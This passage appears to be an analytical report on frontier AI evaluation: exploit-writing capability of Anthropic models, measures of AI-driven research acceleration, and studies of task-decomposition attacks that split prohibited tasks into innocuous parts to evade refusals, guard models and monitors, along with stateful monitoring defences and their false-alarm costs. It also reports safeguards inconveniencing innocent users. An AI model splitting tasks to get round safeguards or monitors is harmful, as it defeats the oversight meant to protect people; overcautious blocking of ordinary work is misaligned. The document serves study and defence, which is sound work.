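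The AI researcher Beren Millidge disagrees and thinks dedicated training probably drove Mythos Preview's jump in cyber skill. The best evidence for this view is that Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 is much larger in cyber skill than in general ability. On Anthropic's index of general ability, which combines many benchmark scores into a single number, R&D World gives Mythos Preview 158.3 and Opus 4.8 155.5, a modest difference. The two models practically tied on graduate-level science questions. With safeguards off, however, Mythos Preview wrote a full exploit in 70.8% of Firefox trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. If cyber skill were purely a by-product of general ability, one might expect it to rise roughly in step with other skills.

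A by-product needn't improve at the same rate as general ability, though, because small gains in reliability compound over a long exploit. The gap between the same two models was also wider on hard software work (77.8% against 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified) than on science questions. So the models did differ in the skills that exploits draw on, but averaging hid much of that difference in the general index.

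Opus 5 is stronger evidence for the by-product view than Mythos Preview, because it repeated much of the jump in exploitation after Anthropic had said it was leaving cyber tasks out of training. thezvi points out that it was also the first Opus model to reach the higher trend in general ability set by the Mythos models. So in both product lines, exploitation and general ability jumped together. If Anthropic's description of Opus 5 is accurate, dedicated training isn't necessary for such a jump, though it could still make the jump larger or earlier.

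### Two explanations that don't fit together

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at exploits to general improvements, and it attributes Opus 5's weaker performance than Mythos 5 to avoiding cyber training. Each explanation is plausible alone, but if general improvements were enough to make Mythos Preview good at exploits, avoiding cyber training does not fully explain why Opus 5 is worse at them.

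Opus 5 wrote full exploits in 52.4% of Firefox trials, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview, even though Opus 5's general ability appears to be at least as high. If Mythos Preview reached 70.8% through general improvement alone, then it had no cyber training either, so leaving out that training can't explain why Opus 5 scored lower.

Model size could explain this. thezvi suspects that a bigger model gains more on the hardest and most dangerous tasks than on everyday ones. On this view, the Mythos models write more exploits because they are larger, and the advantage doesn't show up in the general index because most benchmarks don't need it. The index results are consistent with this explanation. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic scores Opus 5 at 160.7 and Mythos 5 at 159.5 on the index, with overlapping margins of error several points wide. Yet Mythos 5 wrote 1.7 times as many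 Firefox exploits as Opus 5.

Alternatively, as Millidge's reading implies, Mythos Preview may have had more relevant training than the phrase "a downstream consequence" suggests. A company can train a model on difficult memory bugs, or on making programs crash in informative ways, and call it all software engineering. In that case, the omission from Opus 5 may have had a larger effect than the model's size.

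A third possibility is that Mythos 5 received cyber training that Mythos Preview did not. This would explain part of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 5, but not Mythos Preview's own lead. Anthropic says it trained Mythos 5 on internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, followed by further training on behaviour, but it doesn't say whether the training included cyber tasks. The shares in the table therefore compare a model that Anthropic chose not to train on cyber tasks with one whose cyber training is unknown, so they can't measure the effect of leaving those tasks out.

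Anthropic could partly estimate that effect without building a second Opus 5, by giving a finished copy a limited amount of training on exploits and running the Firefox test again. If a little training brought the copy close to Mythos 5, the gap would more likely be due to the missing training. If even a lot of training barely helped, the more likely cause would be size or some other general limit.

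### What "not trained on cyber tasks" leaves in

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 avoids the uncertainty about Mythos 5, but it depends on what Anthropic counts as a cyber task. A model can learn a lot about attacks from material its developer chose for other reasons.

Ordinary bug fixing is the most important example. In a training exercise, a model might have to repair an image viewer that crashes on certain files. It would reproduce the crash, find that the program writes past the end of a block of memory, work out which data lands where, and correct the length check. The exercise contains no attack, and any developer of a coding model would want to include it. But it gives the model practice in triggering a memory flaw and tracing its effects, which covers the lower tiers of ExploitBench and some of the reasoning behind a primitive. If Anthropic gave Opus 5 more or harder exercises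 of this kind than it gave Opus 4.8, much of Opus 5's progress would be unsurprising.

Training text is another source. Anthropic lists Opus 5's knowledge cutoff as May 2026. By then the flaws in the Firefox test had public fixes, and the web may have contained explanations of some of the flaws in the V8 test. A model that had read such an explanation could score above its real skill. This matters less for OSS-Fuzz, whose targets are fully patched. The share of OSS-Fuzz targets with any success still doubled.

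The training data for Opus 5 also included synthetic data generated by other models. If a Mythos model produced some of it, Opus 5 could have learned how that model investigates difficult problems, even from examples about ordinary programming. This is speculation, since Anthropic doesn't name those models. But a developer that wants to withhold a capability would have to check the training data its stronger models generate, as well as its list of training tasks.

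Leaving out cyber tasks still doesn't keep the capability absent. A developer could define cyber tasks more broadly, but it would then lose material that a good coding model needs. Opus 5 is good evidence that leaving out explicit practice at attacks isn't enough to prevent exploit development, but the uncertainty makes it much weaker evidence that general reasoning would produce exploits in a model that had never worked on a memory error.

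### How long the delay lasted

In his review of Opus 5, thezvi predicted that keeping a model at Opus size and leaving out cyber training "won't work for long". He thought it could gain some time, during which defenders would have a relatively better tool than attackers.

Two months later, Opus 5.5 matched Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) places it at the level of Fable 5.1, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.1, on most work. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* reports that Anthropic judged Opus 5.5's cyber skills comparable to Mythos 5.1's and therefore gave it Fable 5.1's stricter safeguards.

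Outsiders can't tell from the scores whether Opus 5.5 was trained on cyber tasks, so its success supports one of two conclusions. If Anthropic again left those tasks out, general improvement was enough to close, in sixty days, a gap the company had presented as deliberate. If Anthropic put them back, leaving them out had delayed the capability only until the company changed its policy.

The size explanation looks weaker in either case. Opus 5.5 belongs to a lower tier than Mythos 5.1. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), it costs $20 per million output tokens, down from $25 for Opus 5, and its output is more than 30% faster. Prices and speeds are poor guides to a model's size, but these don't suggest that Anthropic caught up with the Mythos models at exploits by building a much bigger model.

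Opus 5.5 came out five and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced. That is a fair estimate of how long the Opus line as a whole stayed behind, but it is an upper limit on the delay caused by the training policy, because a cheaper line of models would normally trail the most expensive one anyway.

Within a week, on 28 September, Anthropic released the next tier down, Sonnet 5.5. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model was the first Sonnet to ship with cyber safeguards. Its predecessor, Sonnet 5, had completed no full exploits on ExploitBench.

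## Tests of whether a model can improve its own training code

Suppose a weather service is training a model to forecast rain, and one of its engineers asks Claude for help over several weeks. The chips keep sitting idle, and Claude finds that they are waiting for a slow program that unpacks the data. On the third day of training, the model's error jumps, and Claude traces this to a calculation that rounds its numbers too coarsely. Later, the engineer can afford six trial runs and asks which six would best show whether a larger model is worth the money.

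All of this is ordinary paid engineering, and someone building a large language model would ask for the same help in nearly the same words. Exploit development involves at least one step that few other programmers ever take, such as turning a crash into control over memory, and an AI company can test for that step or block it. Improving training code has no such step, so a company testing for this capability has to measure how hard a problem the model can solve, because it can learn very little from the kind of problem.

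### Speedups converted into hours of human work

Anthropic's system cards used to report a set of automated research tasks as rule-out tests. For each task, Anthropic estimated how much human work a given score represents. One task is to speed up a *kernel*, a small program that does heavy calculation on a chip. Making it 4 times faster counts as one hour of human work, 200 times as eight hours and 300 times as forty. Anthropic reports these results for Opus 5 and two earlier models:

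| Task | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Threshold, and the human work it represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel: best speedup | 372× | 431× | 449× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Training a language model, easier version: average speedup | 51× | 70× | 69× | 4× (4–8 hours) |
| Training a language model, harder version: average speedup | not given | 8× | 14× | 4× (4–8 hours) |
| Training a four-legged robot: highest score | 24.7 | 29.6 | 31.3 | 12 (4 hours) |
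| Forecasting a time series: error, where lower is better | 4.78 | 4.51 | 5.68 | 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Writing a compiler: complex tests passed | 70.4% | 85.3% | 80.9% | 90% (40 hours) |

Speedups above the threshold are hard to interpret. Going from 200 to 300 times on the kernel took an estimated 32 extra hours of human work, and nobody has estimated how long 449 times would take. A big speedup also requires slow starting code. Engineers at AI companies have already spent years improving their real training code, so a model is unlikely to make it 69 times faster. The harder version of the language-model task partly corrects for this by starting from code that is already optimised, and Opus 5 still averaged a 14-fold speedup.

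Opus 5 missed two thresholds, but neither failure is good evidence that it can't improve its own training code. It missed the forecasting threshold, but Opus 4.7, a weaker model overall, had passed, so the failure probably doesn't reflect a basic limit on Opus 5's ability to do AI research. None of the three models reached the 90% threshold on the compiler task, in which a model writes a program that translates an unfamiliar programming language into one a computer can run. However, an engineer can improve training code without writing a compiler.

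Anthropic concluded that the suite "no longer provides evidence" that its models fall short of its risk threshold. It still publishes the scores so that models can be compared, but doesn't rely on them. The models may still fall short of the threshold, because the hardest tasks represent about a week of one person's work and have clear scores, while a research team may spend months on a question before it knows whether it was a good one.

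### What Anthropic relies on instead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling the most serious risks, sets the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if it causes a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic's system cards treat such an acceleration as a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that is attributable to AI.

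For the first route, Anthropic relies mainly on its staff's experience. Employees used Opus 5 extensively before its release, and the company concluded that it was not close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. For the second, Anthropic checks whether scores on its index of general ability are rising faster than the earlier trend, and it uses internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research. Opus 5 was above the old trend but roughly level with Mythos 5, so Anthropic saw no further acceleration. Staff also didn't take up Opus 5 as the company would have expected with a big practical advance.

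Anthropic publishes only some of its internal measures, for competitive reasons. One published measure is Claude's share of merged code, which rose from what Anthropic calls the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80%. This shows how much the company uses the model, but lines of code are a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's assessment in July was that AI helped much more with carrying out engineering work than with research judgement.

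In July, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the tests of autonomy were fully saturated, that Anthropic was now "going on vibes", and that he saw no sign of a fix. His criticism is more justified for the second route than for the first. People who work with a model every day are likely to notice that it can't do their jobs, for reasons a short test could easily miss, but they are in a poor position to judge how much faster the whole company is moving.

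METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, had raised a similar objection in May in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It considered the staff survey weak evidence because of its sample size, its coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

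Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an Anthropic estimate that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which implies making staff roughly 40 times as productive. Redwood Research doubts this and expects that speeding up people's work 40-fold would much more than double progress. But suppose Anthropic is right because half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, which faster staff can't shorten. Staff working 40 times faster would then speed up the project 1.95 times, while staff working only 4 times faster would speed it up 1.6 times. Because most of the gain comes early, a company could be far from the productivity it thinks it needs to double progress and still be close to doubling it.

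### How close Anthropic is to a doubling

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

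METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Progress on Anthropic's index of general ability was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

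The estimate depends heavily on the choice of data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) attributes the difference to METR's access to results from unreleased models. In informal polls, employees estimated their own speedup at up to 12 times, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the company faster by the same amount.

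Whether this crosses Anthropic's threshold depends partly on the meaning of "AI-attributable". METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. But METR's central estimates come very close to meeting the threshold if it requires only that progress has roughly doubled and that AI is the main reason. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had apparently been crossed.

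A few days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the threshold didn't apply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to that decision, although he thinks Anthropic's informal way of judging such thresholds usually gives good results. In a reply to METR, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on how the company measures up to its policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

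McCandlish also defended Anthropic's redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. Moving from published tests to measures of research speed therefore makes results harder for outsiders to examine and dispute, because the best evidence about a company's research speed also shows others how to copy it.

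OpenAI also judges this capability by its effect on research. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, defines two levels of AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. "Critical" requires fully automated AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

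A doubling that came mostly from assistance would therefore be far below OpenAI's Critical level, but it could cross Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's High level may be the more useful warning, because an assistant can change the pace of research long before it replaces anyone. METR was told that Anthropic's models still contribute mainly as assistants. However, none of these levels identifies which subskill a company should withhold, and a measure of research speed can detect an acceleration only after it has begun.

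### Separating the choice of experiments from the coding

If models are already good at engineering, the scarce subskill may be *research taste*, which includes choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions. Most tests of AI research mix this with coding. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two by giving them to different agents. The model being tested was the Researcher, which described experiments and interpreted the results but couldn't write or run the code. The Coder, always Opus 4.8, carried out the experiments and didn't know whether it was working for a person or a model.

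TasteVal has eight private tasks on subjects such as selecting training data, training language models and modelling human preferences. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, and 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had at least two of them attempt each task with the same Coder. They compared the models with the best expert on each task.

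The main measure is how much computing a Researcher needs to reach a given score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. Opus 4.8, released four months earlier, had a multiplier of 0.84. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every fifteen months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved mainly by reaching a good result sooner.

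Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Among runs with a multiplier of at least 0.5, most submissions combined published methods in a way nobody had published before, leaving each method largely unchanged. None contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, 72% of which were also combinations. Good research on tasks of this size therefore consists largely of combining existing methods, and a model can match an expert without inventing new ones.

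Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, whereas the best experts began by measuring how much their results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Models also did worse on four of the tasks when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method. Real research often has no ready-made scoring method, so someone first has to decide what counts as progress. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with only four tasks this could be chance, and the experts never did the tasks without the scoring method.

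TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, and it uses a single chip, while training a leading model takes thousands. Opus 5.5's result therefore doesn't show that it has better taste than the people who run large training projects. But the result does make experiment design a poor candidate for a rule-out test, because the best public models would no longer fail such a test.

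A company would also struggle to withhold this subskill while selling a model that debugs well. The programmer who investigated the library's catalogue program ran a small experiment by varying the length of a title and watching where the letters went. Choosing which six training runs to pay for takes much the same skill, with more money at stake. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the progress they measured may be a by-product of general improvement, and that companies may not yet be training for research taste directly. If so, leaving research taste out of training wouldn't be enough to stop it from improving.

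### Withholding a use instead of a skill

Because the skill is so hard to separate from others, Anthropic has tried restricting who may use it and when. Fable 5's safeguards are meant to keep outsiders from using it to build leading models. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considers this legitimate. He also estimates that around 5% of a typical user's requests trigger the safeguards for model building, cybersecurity and biology combined, enough to noticeably inconvenience people doing innocent work.

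On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), includes speed limits of this kind among five principles for legislation and recommends a legal wait of 60 to 90 days.

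For two weeks, the rule blocks one use of any ability the model has to improve training code. It doesn't reduce that ability, and it doesn't depend on a test of whether the model has it. Researchers can keep using the old model during the two weeks, so the delay is shorter than 14 days. If the new model would have made research 10% faster, work that takes 14 days with the old model would have taken 12.7, so the company loses 1.3 days. If the new model would have doubled the speed, the company loses seven days. With a 90-day wait, the losses would be about 8 and 45 days.

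So the rule slows development little while each model is only slightly better than the last, and more if progress starts to accelerate sharply, which is when a delay would be most valuable. It also limits the speed of the fastest kind of recursive self-improvement. If every model in a chain has to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, the chain can produce at most 26 generations a year, however quickly the models work. A wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce that to between four and six. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

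Alignment, security and other safety research are exempt from the two-week ban, but they use the same subskills. An engineer could use the new model during the ban to speed up training runs for a safety experiment, and the improved code would still be available afterward. Extending the ban to safety work would prevent this, but it would also take the best available model away from the people trying to make it safe.

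Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself what separates capabilities research from safety research, and compares the rule to written instructions that a coding agent is free to ignore. Outside scrutiny is possible in principle, because Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are meant to have access similar to employees'. They could check usage logs to see which model an engineer used on a given day, but they would still have to decide whether a faster training loop written for a safety experiment counted as capabilities research if it was also useful for the next model.

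## Experiments in which users split a task into permitted parts

An evaluator at Anthropic can ask an engineer what a piece of code is for, but a company that sells a model to the public mostly has to infer this from the requests. Glukhov and colleagues' theory suggests that the company will miss many task-decomposition attacks if it judges each request separately. Since 2024, several research groups have measured how often these attacks succeed and how well defences detect them.

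### A strong model that refuses and a weak one that does not

Suppose the best poet in a club refuses to write limericks mocking the treasurer. Another member will write about anyone, but his limericks never scan. Someone who wants to mock the treasurer can ask the best poet for a limerick about a forgetful gardener, which the poet's rule allows. The other member can then change the gardener to the treasurer without having to write a good limerick himself.

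Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired a strong AI model that refused prohibited requests with a weak one that complied but often did the work badly. The strong model did the hard, innocent part of each task, and the weak model did the easy, prohibited part. The researchers chose the division in advance for two kinds of task and left it to the weak model for two others.

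| Task | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw (Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus) | 3% | 0% | 43% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3) | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| Hacking scripts (Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus) | 11% | 2% | 22% |

The fourth task was to write tweets that would turn particular readers against a politician. The pair of models again did better than either alone, but GPT-4 simulated the readers, so this is weak evidence of how real people would react.

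Some pairs of models gained much less than those in the table. Mixtral wrote flawed code 25% of the time alone and 31% of the time with Claude 3 Opus. Splitting a task usually helped little or not at all when one model did every part, so most of the improvement came from combining two different models.

GPT-4 also judged the code and the scripts, and the researchers didn't try hard to jailbreak the strong models, though that might have worked better. All of these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products, but success generally rose when either model in a pair was stronger. The main conclusion is that a developer that tests only its own model can miss what a customer could do by combining it with another. That conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers, and Jones and colleagues repeated it when a major machine-learning conference published the study in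 2025.

### Splitting a question compared with asking it directly

Many early tests of misuse used tasks that a weak model could do or questions that strong models answered without refusing, so they didn't measure how much an attacker gains by splitting up a task. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses questions that weak models got wrong, that safety-trained models refused, and that strong models without those safeguards could answer. About 1% of the 4,800 computer-generated candidates met these criteria, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions in biology and some others in cybersecurity.

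The table shows the share of biology questions the attacker answered correctly. The last column shows the results when a small open model split each question into parts, sent the parts to the strong model and worked out an answer from the replies.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
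| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 86% | 81% |

Splitting a task helped most with the models that refused most often. With GPT-5 it worked far better than any jailbreak, while with o3-mini it worked barely better than asking directly.

The rise from 1% to 51% overstates what an attacker would gain from GPT-5. A refusal scores zero, but someone guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so the gain over guessing is about half as large. With only 50 questions, a score near 50% could be off by as much as 14 points.

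Brown and colleagues also tried splitting similar questions that the strong model was willing to answer, and this lowered accuracy. The gains on refused questions therefore came from getting around the refusals. If a developer has only blocked a capability, splitting may recover it. The experiment is no evidence that splitting would produce an answer the strong model lacked the ability to give.

### Agents that do one part at a time

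A question is easier to split into parts than a job, because the parts of a job have to fit together. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this with DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents in a simulated company with databases, file storage and a chat system. Nearly half the tasks involve tampering with audit records or committing financial crime.

The researchers designed the tasks to be splittable, starting from 101 hand-written outlines of steps that depend on one another. GPT-4o, an older model, then divided each finished task into three to nine parts, six on average. The agent received one part at a time and remembered nothing of the earlier conversations, but its changes to the company's files remained.

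To check that the parts looked harmless, the researchers gave all 1,522 to three guard models, which are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. Each guard received one part at a time, without the rest of the task, and labelled about 97% of them harmless. A person checked 150 of the labels and agreed with 95% to 99% of them, depending on the guard. Even a guard that flags only 3% of parts at random will flag at least one part in about 17% of six-part tasks.

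| Agent | Refused the whole task | Refused any part | Completed the whole task | Completed the split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 15% | 0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 17% | 0% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |

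Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than the smaller models from the same companies. More frequent refusals could explain about a third of the gap for Opus 5 and just over half for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest came from mistakes. After reading some of the transcripts, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed these mistakes to overthinking. They ran the larger models only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

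How much splitting helps seems to depend on how the tasks were designed. Another benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, consists of 365 tasks that other researchers took from collections of single requests. Splitting these raised GPT-5-mini's success from 33% to 49%, compared with a rise from zero to 68% on DecompBench. A typical prohibited task may therefore not split as well as one written to be split.

Sending the parts in separate conversations can also raise the success rate. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two tasks, one about phishing and one about a weapon, which an expert had already divided. The average success rate was 19% when the models got all the parts in one message, 26% when they got them one after another in the same conversation, and 37% when each part had its own conversation. Success meant producing at least half the items on a scoring list, so many successes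 were incomplete. Splitting made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4.

### How a stateful defence works

A stateful defence has to decide which old requests to keep and which to read together. Suppose a company wants to know which customers are planning surprise parties. One customer asks how to bake a cake for forty people, then when a certain hall is open, then how to get a colleague out of the office for an hour. A filter that reads these requests separately finds nothing unusual.

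Brown and colleagues measured this weakness on their 2025 benchmark. They tested how well a standard guard model could separate the parts of refused questions from the parts of similar questions that models answer willingly. It scored 0.60, which is the chance that it ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The same guard scored 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of each attack raised its score to 0.76 on the question parts and 0.89 on jailbreaks.

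The stateful defence gives every request a suspicion score and keeps up to thirty of each user's most suspicious ones. When a new request arrives, a second model reads the kept requests together and decides whether to block the user. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the defence scored 0.86, compared with 0.71 when the same model judged requests one at a time. A smaller guard model improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Keeping the most suspicious requests worked better than keeping the most recent ones, because a run of innocent requests can't displace earlier suspicious ones. Users who mixed in a lot of innocent requests could still cause many more false alarms.

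Magnet, Isak and Dressman's detector, stores a checklist for each user instead of old messages. Experts first list the components of each attack they are worried about, much as testers choose subskills by working backwards from an attack. For a surprise party, the list might include a cake, a hall, a guest list and an excuse. After each conversation, a model ticks the components that the answers supplied. The ticks are permanent, and the system flags a user who has collected enough components from any one list. In a test on 336 histories, Magnet caught 75% of attacks, while judging each conversation separately caught 45%. More than 95% of the flags were correct with either method. But Magnet can detect only attacks that an expert has already broken down, and the researchers assumed that each attacker used only one account.

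Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a defence for attackers who use several accounts. It handles each request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives the request a suspicion score.
2. Another program converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds it to the most similar group of earlier conversations, whichever accounts they came from.
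3. The system stores the most suspicious conversations in each group.
4. If the new request looks suspicious enough, or its group has gathered enough suspicious material, a language model reads the request alongside the worst of the group and decides whether to allow it.

Three accounts that mention the same hall and date might therefore end up in one group. Few requests reach the fourth step, so the defence added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

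The researchers tested the defence on attacks in which an AI supervisor gave parts of security puzzles to agents in separate accounts. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the defence caught 81% to 87% of attacks while refusing 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% at a similar rate of false alarms. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the defence caught 66% and the monitor 55%, and both refused about 1.5% of harmless conversations. An attack counted as caught if the system refused any of its requests, so some attackers may have got most of what they wanted before they were caught.

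Six people then spent two months attacking the defence with full knowledge of how it worked. They found ways to delay detection, which led to improvements. They also found that it caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variants of the same jailbreak. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete parts of a task.

### False alarms and stored conversations

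Because attacks are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 1.5% means refusing many harmless conversations for each attack caught. One of the simulated streams had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. At that rate, the defence would refuse about 400 harmless conversations to catch about 33 of 50 attacks, or about 12 for each attack caught. If attacks were ten times rarer and nothing else changed, it would refuse about 120 for each attack caught. The actual number would probably be higher, since the defence also caught fewer attacks as harmless traffic grew.

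A monitor can also flag harmless conversations. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitoring set-ups on records of agents at work. It allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, a much looser limit than a real company would want. A *sequential monitor*, which rereads the whole conversation as each message arrives, flagged 96% of the harmful split tasks, compared with 78% for a monitor that read only the latest message.

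But the sequential monitor's first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task in only 17% of cases. The best set-up reached 50%, a slightly inflated figure because the researchers chose the flagging thresholds using the test data. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, and many of those the researchers inspected were for preparation that was harmless in itself. An early flag prevents the harm but gives a human reviewer little evidence that anything was wrong.

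Monitors also flagged conversations in which the agent refused as soon as a request became harmful. Most of the models that Pramod and colleagues used as monitors flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations, even when they had instructions to judge the agent's actions. A company that relied on such a monitor would send many users to human review after the agent had already refused the harmful request.

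Every defence of this sort also requires the company to keep records of users' requests. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), which proposes a way to retrieve old requests that share a hidden goal, lists the difficulties: getting consent, deciding how long to keep the histories and who may read them, and auditing their use. These are serious concerns for customers who send a model their private source code. The paper acknowledges that nobody outside the companies can estimate how common these attacks are, because the evidence is in private logs.

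### Accounts that a company cannot connect

An attack split into ordinary requests is hard to detect mainly because so many honest customers ask for the same things. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how well any defence could work in this situation when the attacker's accounts also have no visible connection.

They imagine an ideal defender that sees every request from every account and knows exactly what each answer would provide. It doesn't know who will combine the answers. To stop a task, it has to block one necessary part, and because it can't tell which requests for that part come from the attacker, it has to block the honest ones as well. The cheapest choice is the part that the fewest honest customers want. Let $D$ be the number of honest requests it would have to block to stop every task in this way, and $B$ the number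 it is willing to block on average. If the attacker asks for each part only once, the lowest success rate the defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{B}{D}\right)$$

In the researchers' data, $D$ was 1,998 of 11,393 honest requests, so stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5% of honest requests. If a company blocked only 1% of them, or about 114 requests, attackers would still succeed about 94% of the time.

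The size of $D$ affects whether a company can withhold a capability by refusing to help with its subskills. If thousands of engineers ask why a data loader stalls, $D$ is enormous, and refusing to answer is not a practical way to stop anyone. Refusal would be much more practical for an unusual part with few honest uses, such as a certain kind of exploit primitive.

The defender does better if honest customers are recognisable. If they all have long-standing accounts and the attacker's accounts are new, the defender can stop every attack while refusing only 0.8% of honest requests. This assumes the attacker gives up after one refusal. If the defender can refuse at most 1% of honest requests, an attacker who can try each part twice succeeds 37% of the time, and one who can try each part sixteen times succeeds 92% of the time.

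Sun and colleagues then tested eight practical defences on 91 small programming tasks, including a version of the monitor that groups similar conversations. Each defence could block at most 1% of honest requests for the same functions and 0.5% of unrelated requests. On the main test, attackers succeeded on 97.6% of tasks against the best defence that kept to both limits. An imaginary defence that knew who was combining the answers stopped every attack and blocked no honest requests, so a better understanding of each request would not have been enough.

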